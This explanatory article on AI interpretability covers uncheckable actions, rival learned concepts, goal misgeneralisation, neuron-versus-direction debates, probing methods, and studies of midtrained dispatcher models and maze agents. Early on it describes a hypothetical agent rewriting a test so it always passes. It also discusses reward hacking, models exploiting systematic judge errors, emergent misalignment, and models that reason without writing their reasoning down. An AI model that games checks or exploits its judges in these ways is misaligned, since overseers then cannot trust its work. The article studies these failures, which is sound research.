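# How a model's internal concepts shape its behaviour when its actions cannot be directly checked

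## Actions that cannot be checked, and what an internal concept is

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) train and test their systems on work that people can judge, then rely on them for work that people cannot. A system's behaviour on that work depends on what it learned in training, which people can only partly infer from good results on the work they can judge. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained AI systems, therefore look for the concepts a system has formed and ask whether those concepts explain its behaviour.

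Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to move its payments code to a new database. The agent submits a change of 40,000 lines that passes every automated test. The two engineers who must approve the change can follow any single page, but they cannot tell how the pages work together, whether the new code copes with rare failures, or whether some part of it does something nobody asked for. The change is an *uncheckable action*, meaning one whose quality the people responsible cannot judge from the action or its visible results, even when they try.

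Several obstacles could keep the engineers from checking the change, and they call for different remedies. The engineers may lack the skill. If the change uses a method for handling simultaneous transactions that neither has studied, more time will not help them, though a specialist might. The evidence may be incomplete or altered. If the agent rewrote a test so that it always passes, even the specialist will reach the wrong verdict, because the log no longer shows what the code does. There may also be too much to read. At 400 lines an hour, reading the change takes 100 hours, not counting the time needed to work out how line 300 affects line 31,000. Finally, the consequences may appear too late. An error in the year-end accounts could surface eleven months later, after the company has built much more on top of the change.

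These obstacles affect training as well as approval, because developers train models on verdicts from people or automated systems. The Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes verdicts that are noisy because experts disagree, verdicts that are too expensive to collect, and verdicts that are systematically wrong. The team is most worried about systematic error. Random noise in the training reward tends to average out over many examples, but a consistent gap between that reward and the one a perfect judge would give does not. A model capable enough to predict the gap can learn to exploit it, much as a student can learn to write what a less able teacher will mark as correct.

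An unchecked action differs from an uncheckable one. If the engineers approve the change without reading it, they have skipped a check that they might have been able to make, and more effort or money would fix the problem. More effort does not help with an uncheckable action, so somebody has to find another kind of evidence. The boundary can shift, since a new tool or a better-trained reviewer can make an action checkable that was not checkable last year. It is also blurred, because a check that takes enough effort or money is practically impossible.

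### A proof that nobody can read

A mathematical result from November 2026 does not quite fit the definition. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A person skimming one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it.

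Within a day of the release, volunteers had confirmed that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did this using four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

- The statement has to be right. It already stood in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had vetted it. Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof, as the German news site KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.
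- The code has to compile. Dozens of people built it and obtained the same exported file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), counted 175,187 modules without an error, and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- The code has to prove that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that holds only Mathlib's version.
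- The proof has to be valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these programs carry a guarantee of their own: a formal argument, which takes set theory for granted, shows that neither will let a false proof through.

So the proof was checkable, although no one could read it. The definition is about judging an action from its visible results, and the checkers' verdict is such a result. The obstacles to checking were overcome because software could read the proof mechanically, without insight, and the checkers ran on an inert export, which kept any malicious code in the source files away from them. They gave an answer within a day.

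All this worked because a few readable lines captured everything people wanted to know. The payments change has no such lines. Its tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, and nobody has managed to express "does nothing that the company would object to" in Lean. Even for the proof, the verdict settles only one question. KIberblick noted on 22 November that nobody had yet understood the argument, so nobody could judge how illuminating its ideas were. An action is therefore checkable or uncheckable with respect to a particular question about it.

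### How long the tasks have become

Models can now do work not far from an overnight rewrite of a payments system. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities by *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time skilled people take. To estimate it, METR records how long people take on a large collection of tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from those times. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. These are hours of human work, and agents usually finish several times faster (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), so an agent can produce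 more than three working days' worth of work overnight for someone to review.

The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it is evidence about how much work people will have to review, and only indirect evidence about work that cannot be checked. An agent can also pass an automatic score without doing the job well. In earlier studies, METR found that agents did substantially worse when judges scored their work as a whole. METR's reviewers also check suspicious runs by hand for *reward hacking*, earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend.

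There is less evidence on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. That finding depends on experts who could recognise a useful evaluation, so it doesn't show how to score models when experts can't judge their work.

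A reviewer who cannot judge the work might still read the model's written reasoning, the notes that many models produce before they answer. But these notes may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and gives this as one reason to directly examine what happens inside the model.

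### Networks, activations and directions

A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these parameters a little at a time so that the output improves, without anyone writing rules into the network. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that, as a result, people know the arithmetic exactly but do not know why it produces the behaviour they see.

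A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes new numbers from the lists and adds them back in. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a score for every token that might come next. An agent is a language model run repeatedly, with some of the tokens it produces serving as commands to a computer.

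An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input position. It helps to picture it as an arrow. Two numbers fix an arrow on a sheet of paper, and several thousand fix one in a space of several thousand dimensions, which nobody can draw but where the same geometry holds. A *direction* is a vector in that space. To find how far an activation h points along a direction u of length one, multiply the matching entries and add up the products:

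h · u = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … + hₙuₙ

If u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product of u with the activation (3, 4) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and with (4, −3) it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. If u stands for "this text is in French", the concept is strongly present in the first activation and absent in the second.

Researchers have to show that this condition holds. They look for directions with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from activations, and test them by steering (adding a direction while the model runs) or ablation (removing one). Some concepts may also need more than one dimension. Anthropic's researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, expect that most methods could adapt to this with little change. It would be a much more serious problem if concepts did not behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

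An *internal concept* is a property of the input or situation that the network computes and that its later computation can use. For the payments agent, candidates might be "this function moves money" or "the reviewers will run this test again". A property counts as an internal concept even if later computation never uses it, so experiments have to show whether it does.

An internal concept is different from a word, and from the label people attached to the training examples. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, an account from 2024, describes Anthropic's work that year on its Claude Sonnet model, which found internal features that respond to the same subject in several languages and in pictures as well as text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image network that recognises a fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding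 it. The photographs were labelled with the name of the fish, but the network had learned to detect the fingers, and its answers were right as long as the photographs kept showing fishermen.

### Neurons or directions

Researchers have disputed for years whether an internal concept is the same thing as a neuron, and the argument intensified again in late 2026. A neuron is one small unit within a layer. It multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum to produce a single value. If each neuron stood for one concept, reading a network would mostly mean listing which concept each neuron stood for.

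Early evidence went against the idea that each neuron stands for one concept. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The favoured explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores concepts as overlapping patterns across them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts, in which values of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog" and 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". This takes fewer neurons, but "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple". On this view, researchers must first recover the patterns. They usually do this by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection.

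In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the older view, argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in one open language model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, counted separately) have one main job, and about 7% have two related ones. Cammarata thinks much of the apparent mixture developed from a single original job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

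Other results support the same conclusion without relying on that judgement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron values in the expert modules of another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, though it still found some neurons that each had unrelated jobs.

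*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by two Anthropic researchers (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

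*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published at the end of November, replies to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues. It reports a test of 23 open models in which larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each of those neurons might still have a clear function, so the result does not refute Cammarata, but it makes it less likely that a concept such as "the reviewers will not notice this" sits in one neuron where somebody could look it up. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that changing a single fact usually requires changing many neurons.

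The two sides differ less than they appear to, because each neuron also writes along a direction of its own. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron acts on the activation by adding one fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's value. The two sides still disagree about whether the neurons' directions are the best ones for reading the network, or whether researchers do better with directions they have learned separately. The definition of an internal concept allows either view. Most current tools, and most experiments on truth, goals and character, use learned features or directions.

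Finding a direction also does not settle what it represents. In *Interpretability*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks whether researchers who think they have found what a model believes have instead found what the model thinks its user believes. That difference could decide whether the engineers with 40,000 lines of code in front of them trust the agent's report that the new code is safe. They would want to know whether the agent computed anything like "this will lose payments", and whether that affected what it submitted. The general question is how far a concept a model has learned determines what it does when nobody can check the result. It is also whether researchers can find that concept, show that behaviour depends on it, and predict what the model will do before anyone has to rely on it.

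## Why checked behaviour does not settle which concept was learned

The engineers reviewing the payments change can consider the agent's record as well as the code. The agent has done many smaller jobs for the company, and people checked those and found them good. That record is evidence about the new job, but it is incomplete, as an argument with four premises shows.

1. Training and testing constrain a network's behaviour only on checked cases.
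2. Several concepts lead to the same behaviour on all of those cases.
3. The same concepts lead to different behaviour on some uncheckable actions.
4. The network computes some of these concepts and not others.

If all four hold, the network's uncheckable actions depend on which concepts it learned, and we cannot tell from its checked work which concepts those were. This conclusion also assumes that the network acts on what it computes.

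*Rival concepts* are concepts that lead to the same behaviour on every checked case and different behaviour on others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the payments agent. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the model could have learned either "this code is correct" or "the engineer would label this code correct". These two concepts lead to different predictions on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

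Friedl and colleagues also state the problem formally. Let U be the objective that developers train on and Ũ some other objective. A training environment is ambiguous between them if both have the same set of best policies, or ways of acting, under every distribution σ of training cases:

best policies for U under σ = best policies for Ũ under σ, for every σ used in training

Suppose that the training method could return any agent that does as well as possible on the training cases, and that pursuing Ũ in some other cases leads to very bad outcomes by the standard of U. The method may then return an agent that competently pursues Ũ in those other cases, because that agent already has a perfect score in training. Earlier work by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues named this failure *goal misgeneralisation* and demonstrated it in trained agents.

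### How much a good record rules out

Checked behaviour gives some information about unchecked behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much, for an agent that chooses actions using an internal model of cause and effect. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI has learned the exact success rates among its training patients, which are two in five for A and three in five for B. Its developers then consider using it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

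Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that match all the observed frequencies, including how often each outcome occurs with each blood pressure. If the AI has the first, it will predict that B succeeds in 80% of the new patients and A in 20%, so it will prescribe B. If it has the second, it will predict 40% for B and 80% for A, so it will prescribe A. Watching it treat the original patients for longer would not show which model it has, because both make the same predictions for those patients.

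Before anyone has seen the AI act, the advantage it assigns to B over A could be anywhere from −1 to +1. Its record narrows that range to between −0.4 and +0.8, so it could still choose either. A theorem in the same paper gives the exact condition under which a record rules a choice out, and this condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in training. The engineers can therefore rely on the agent's record more for the routine parts of the change than for the rare failures that worry them.

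Language models also agree less on rare cases than on common ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting numbers. The models' predictions converged quickly and reliably for frequent words, but less so for infrequent ones. This shows that the same training recipe can leave behaviour unsettled where examples are scarce, although differences in output do not show that the models learned different concepts.

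### The cheapest crew and the proper crew

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built two rival motivations into language models. The models act as dispatchers who assign trading crews to voyages in an invented world. A dispatcher can pick the cheapest crew or follow the Charter, a rulebook that ranks crews by things like skill and how long they have waited for work, and never mentions cost.

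The researchers trained each model on 190 million tokens of documents about one of the two kinds of dispatcher. This stage, *midtraining*, comes after a model's general training on text and before it learns to answer as an assistant. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 example decisions in which the cheapest crew was also the one the Charter required, so the examples fit either motive. When the researchers tested the models on choices where the two crews differed, the model trained on Charter documents picked the Charter's crew 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

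So rival concepts can produce the predicted split in a language model, and something outside the checked examples, here the earlier documents, can determine which of the two behaviours a model shows. The split was also easy to overturn. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the Charter model picked the Charter's crew only 13% of the time, and the profit model picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

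Talking to the models would not have revealed the change. The Charter model that had seen the 164 contrary examples knew the rules about as well as the one that had not, and was about as likely to say it preferred following rules to making a profit. The setting is artificial and most conditions had a single training run, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the shift.

### Three ways the argument could fail

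The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because a network may rely on a loose set of heuristics rather than a single concept. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point, which should have been easy if it had worked out Newton's law to predict the orbits. Its force predictions were poor, and they implied a different, nonsensical law of gravitation for each subset of the data.

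Language models do something comparable when they compare lengths. Asked whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, a model could convert both to metres. The sign of this sum then gives the answer, where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units:

log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

With both lengths in the same unit, the base-10 logarithm of 110 cm minus that of 1.2 m is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested whether models compute anything like this. When a small Qwen model compared metric lengths that were close, two crude cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) accounted for 76% of the variation in its preference, while the two lengths on a common scale accounted for less than 4%. Altering the parts of the activations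 that carried the cues also shifted the model's answers more effectively than altering parts that matched the other explanations.

These results modify the argument but don't refute it. Each cue is still an internal concept, because the network computes it. When the two lengths are far apart, the cues tend to support the same, correct answer, and Sasaki and colleagues found that the errors are concentrated where the cues conflict. But predicting the model's behaviour now requires knowing several concepts and how much weight each carries. The payments agent may have no single concept of "this is safe" to look for. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and more capable models may convert units properly.

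Another objection is that training may favour the concept its designers had in mind. The result of Friedl and colleagues assumes that the training method does not favour any one of several equally successful agents, but real methods might. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares several methods for training agents in simple games. In two games about a mouse and some cheese, every method scored well on levels where the intended goal and its rival agree. The methods differed in how well their agents did on levels where the goals conflict.

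Developers could therefore choose a method that tends to produce the intended goal. But to find one, the researchers needed game levels where the goals conflict and someone can tell which goal the agent followed. Developers have no such levels for actions they cannot check, so they would have to trust that a method that worked in the games would also work for those actions.

Training can also favour a solution that generalises badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on many unrelated questions. They varied the learning schedule to see whether training could reach a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but did less harm to the model's wider behaviour. They found no strong examples.

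Prompts and context matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that the damage varied by question, and that they could predict a fine-tuned model's score on a question from the activations the question had produced in the model before fine-tuning. Among the dispatchers, the Charter model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples kept to the Charter when doing so became more expensive, but the version with 2% contrary examples abandoned it more often as the price rose. One network can thus act on different motives in different situations. A prediction about an uncheckable action needs to account for the concepts a network has learned, which of them the situation activates, and what happens when they conflict.

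### Red diamonds in a maze

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a few models at a time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained hundreds of small agents, enough to look for patterns in how training shapes their goals. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

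Each agent saw a picture of an 8-by-8 maze containing a goal object with one colour and one shape. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it, and the episode ended after 200 steps if it had not arrived. There were twelve kinds of goal, each black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Brown and Young trained one agent on each kind. They then trained copies of all twelve agents further on each of the eight red or black goals, which added 96 agents, for a total of 108. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that sometimes also held a distractor, an object that earned nothing, bringing the total to 298.

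Afterwards the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. The 24 kinds of object made 276 pairs, and each agent faced every pair 100 times. For agents that had only seen one object at a time, these tests were *out-of-distribution*, meaning the inputs differed in kind from those in training. Their training had never rewarded choosing one object over another.

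The agents might have wandered about at random. In fact their choices were orderly enough for 24 scores, one per object, to summarise all 276 pairs. The scores work like chess ratings, and the probability that an agent picks object A over object B depends only on the difference between them:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance. To test the summary, Brown and Young calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted the favourite 89.73% of the time.

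Shape generally mattered more than colour. The agents were drawn most strongly to crosses and least to black, the colour of the maze walls. Earlier training also affected what they sought. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought out blue things and diamonds. One trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses became keener on red, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. All of these agents had the same final task, and their preferences differed because of what they had learned before it.

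#### Predicting an agent from its training

*Latent policy gradient* is Brown and Young's method for predicting an agent's choices from a description of its training, without looking at the agent. It stands in for the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ marks the object's colour and shape, and S is a table of constants that says how readily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others. The method simulates training by repeatedly adjusting w so that the simulated agent chooses its goal more often. A second stage starts from the numbers that the first one produced. Each value then plays the part of a score, with "reach neither object" fixed at zero. All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted constants.

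The researchers measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. Latent policy gradient had an average error of 0.1532 for agents from held-out pipelines, meaning training sequences it had not been fitted to. Guessing that every outcome was equally likely gave 0.3679. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices, the best that any method of this kind could do, gave 0.0921 on the full data. Latent policy gradient therefore closes a little over three quarters of the gap between guessing and that limit.

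In a harder test, the method was fitted on agents with one stage of training and then predicted agents with two, with an error of 0.1851, against 0.3776 for guessing. On held-out pipelines, a version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse than the full method, with an error of 0.2073. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full method, at 0.1554. Order therefore explains little of the overall variation, though it does have effects in particular cases.

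#### A red cross or a blue diamond

The agent that trained only on red diamonds would have earned full marks in training by seeking red things, diamonds or any object at all. If it is then given a red cross and a blue diamond, the cross matches the training objects only in colour and the diamond matches them only in shape.

According to Brown and Young, this agent strongly prefers red objects in general and has only a weak preference for diamonds, which suggests that it will go for the red cross. Their method gives a prediction for this particular pair. If training on goal g runs until the simulated agent stops changing, the value of any object x becomes

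v(x) = v₀(x) + k × sim(x, g)

Here v₀ is the object's value before training, and sim(x, g) is its similarity to the goal, calculated from S. The constant k is chosen so that the goal itself reaches its target value, which is 1.43 with the published constants. For this agent, k is 0.366.

| Object | Value before training | Similarity to red diamond | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | −1.76 | 8.72 | 1.43 |
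| Red cross | −1.38 | 3.66 | −0.04 |
| Blue diamond | −1.57 | 3.63 | −0.24 |

The red cross leads by 0.20, so if the agent reaches either object, there is about a 55% chance that it reaches the red cross. Overall, the agent has roughly a 35% chance of reaching the red cross, 29% of reaching the blue diamond and 36% of reaching neither. These figures are calculated from the published constants, and they make the choice closer than the agent's measured preference for red would suggest.

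The similarity figures explain the near-tie. Being red adds 4.87 to the red cross's similarity, more than the 3.85 that being a diamond adds to the blue diamond's. But in the fitted model, training on red diamonds makes crosses less attractive, which reduces the red cross's figure by 1.21, while being blue reduces the blue diamond's by only 0.23. A set of weights describes what this agent has learned better than either "go to red" or "go to diamonds", much as with the cues for comparing lengths.

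The study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed for each agent. The scores summarise choices, and the researchers did not look in the activations for anything corresponding to "red". The results support the first three premises well and show that training history can substitute for the missing evidence, but they do not establish whether a concept inside the network produced the choices.

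### Whether language models are this predictable

The maze study is an early test of a wider research programme, *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, which aims to predict how AI systems will behave on out-of-distribution inputs by modelling how their goals, beliefs and motivations develop during training. A goal here is a variable that helps to predict behaviour, whether or not anyone can find it among the activations, so the term is looser than "internal concept". The programme relies on four increasingly demanding assumptions, and its supporters hope to show that they hold for language models.

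The most modest assumption is that out-of-distribution behaviour has some structure. The dispatchers' 90% and 92% support it, and so does the finding that activations from before fine-tuning predict misalignment after it. But the structure may not be the kind that researchers expect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but much of that recovery depended on response lengths in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

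A stronger assumption is that a few interpretable variables capture the structure. The two cues for comparing lengths fit this assumption, at least for a narrow task. Zhang and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in overlapping ways on training questions and unrelated ones, which could happen if a few variables were responsible for both. However, *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. The orbit model also gives reason for caution, because its implied law of gravitation changed with the data.

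The programme then assumes that information about training is enough to predict how these variables develop, without data from the finished model. With the dispatchers, knowing which documents a model had read was enough to predict which motive would appear after ambiguous fine-tuning. But later stages of training can weaken or remove the documents' effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it less aligned in settings that resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In another dispatcher experiment, Charter documents raised Charter-following by 34% over a control when followed by supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A theory that predicts these variables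 would therefore need to model each later stage too, as latent policy gradient does for two stages in a maze.

The last and most demanding assumption is that what researchers learn from some systems carries over to new training pipelines and new situations. Latent policy gradient achieved this for mazes. In language models, Baines and colleagues found a somewhat general pattern: a 2% share of contrary examples weakened the earlier motive across models of different sizes. Their attempts to get good behaviour to carry over were less successful. They fine-tuned models on examples of five Charter rules and relied on the documents alone to teach the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, against 19% without the documents, while a smaller Gemma model followed them 37% of the time, against 26%. In a separate test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on half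 of its rules made models use the other half less.

The programme's supporters acknowledge that nobody has directly demonstrated either of the last two assumptions in language models. The dispatchers also complicate the idea that we can infer a model's motive from what it has learned. After reinforcement learning, a Charter model that wrote out its reasoning often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the midtraining documents, but then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

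## A concept that is present and a concept that is used

One of the dispatcher models quoted the Charter while it reasoned and then chose the cheapest crew. A researcher who looked inside that model for the Charter's rules might well have found them, and would then have predicted the wrong crew. The payments agent's activations may likewise contain the information that the new code will lose payments, but the agent may not use that information when it decides what to submit.

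An internal concept is *readable* if somebody can recover it from the activations. It is *used* if changing it changes what the model does. It is *complete* if nothing else in the network affects the behaviour in question. The engineers would like a complete explanation of what their agent does, but researchers usually have evidence only for something weaker.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a learned concept. The part must become active when the model processes instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must eliminate or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network fails at sums it used to get right. The first condition roughly corresponds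 to the concept being readable, and the second to its being used. Freiesleben does not require completeness. The paper defines a *human concept* as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively.

A concept can be learned to different degrees, as when a child can add positive numbers but not negative ones. Freiesleben also discusses a proposal by Boge that networks learn stand-ins, which work like a concept in some contexts but don't capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. A stand-in could meet both conditions in every case a researcher tries, so rival concepts remain a problem even for people who can edit a network's activations at will.

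### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs and labels each one according to whether the concept applies. The researcher runs the model on them, saves the activation h at a chosen layer and position, and fits a list of weights w and a number b so that this formula predicts the labels:

P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

With labels y of +1 and −1, fitting means choosing w and b to make the following quantity as small as possible.

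sum over examples of log(1 + e^−y(w · h + b)) + λ|w|²

The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs it has not seen. Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector in the same direction.

If a probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers can recover the label. The concept can therefore be read from the activation, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, not causes.

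A probe's success may not even mean that the network computed the concept, because a probe with enough adjustable numbers can memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, a high score reflects the probe's own capacity to memorise. A probe is more convincing when it does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

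The wording of the input also causes trouble. Activations are computed from the text, so anything a reader could guess from the vocabulary can probably be read from the activations too. A researcher can measure this by training a classifier on the text alone and comparing its score with that of a classifier trained on the activations.

### When the wording gives the answer away

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for what a request requires, which matters for agents. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether carrying it out changes anything in the world, as a booking does. These three yes-or-no labels give eight classes. For each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers trained probes on 1,600 requests, 200 per class. They used activations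 from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply.

Three text-only classifiers were trained on the same requests. The first used weighted counts of words and word pairs, the second also used short strings of characters, and the third used numerical summaries of each sentence from E5, a separate language model. The scores below count a request as correct only if all three labels are right.

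| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations, four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character strings | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence summaries (E5) | 84.1% | 37.3% |

Most of the probes' success on the 920 ordinary requests could come from vocabulary. The probes score 94%, but counting words gets 83%, and guessing would get one in eight right. The probes' score is therefore weaker evidence of an internal concept than it appears when compared only with guessing.

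The 220 misleading requests contain wording that suggests a wrong label. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests checking a live inventory, but the request already gives the number it asks for. On these requests, the accuracy of the Llama model's probe fell from 94.0% to 60.5%. It still beat the word-count baseline by about 22 points, which is better evidence that the activations contain something beyond surface wording. The probe was almost always right about whether a misleading request would change the world (97%), but much less reliable about whether it needed outside information (73%) or processing (67%).

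The scores may have fallen because the probes learned to detect wording, or because the models misread the requests and the probes accurately detected the resulting mistaken representation. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at what the models did with the requests as well as the probes' accuracy against the correct labels.

Choo and colleagues asked the models to classify the ordinary requests in words, after showing them four examples. The models got between 54% and 69% right, far below the accuracy of the probes trained on their activations. Information can therefore be readable from a model's activations even when the model does not report it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the probes learned from 1,600 labelled examples, and a different prompt might have produced better answers. The study did not test whether the models use this information when they choose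 a tool.

### Directions from averages and from dictionaries

Researchers can also find a direction by subtracting the mean activation for inputs where the concept does not apply from the mean for inputs where it does. If these means are (1, 1) and (4, 5), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The mean for inputs with the concept has a component of 6.4 along v, and the mean for those without it has a component of 1.4.

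The difference of means and a probe can give different directions from the same data. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to the activation whenever it is present, and something unrelated adds a large, variable amount to the second number only. A probe detects the concept best by giving little weight to the noisy second number, so its direction will be close to (1, 0). The difference of means will be close to (1, 1), which is the change the network itself makes, so it is the better direction for imitating the concept.

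Both methods need somebody to decide in advance which concept to look for. A *sparse dictionary* does not. It is the large collection of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, and it approximates each activation as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are the dictionary's directions and b is an offset, all fixed across inputs. The f's are strengths, which are never negative and change from input to input. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then decide what to call a direction by looking at the inputs that make its strength largest.

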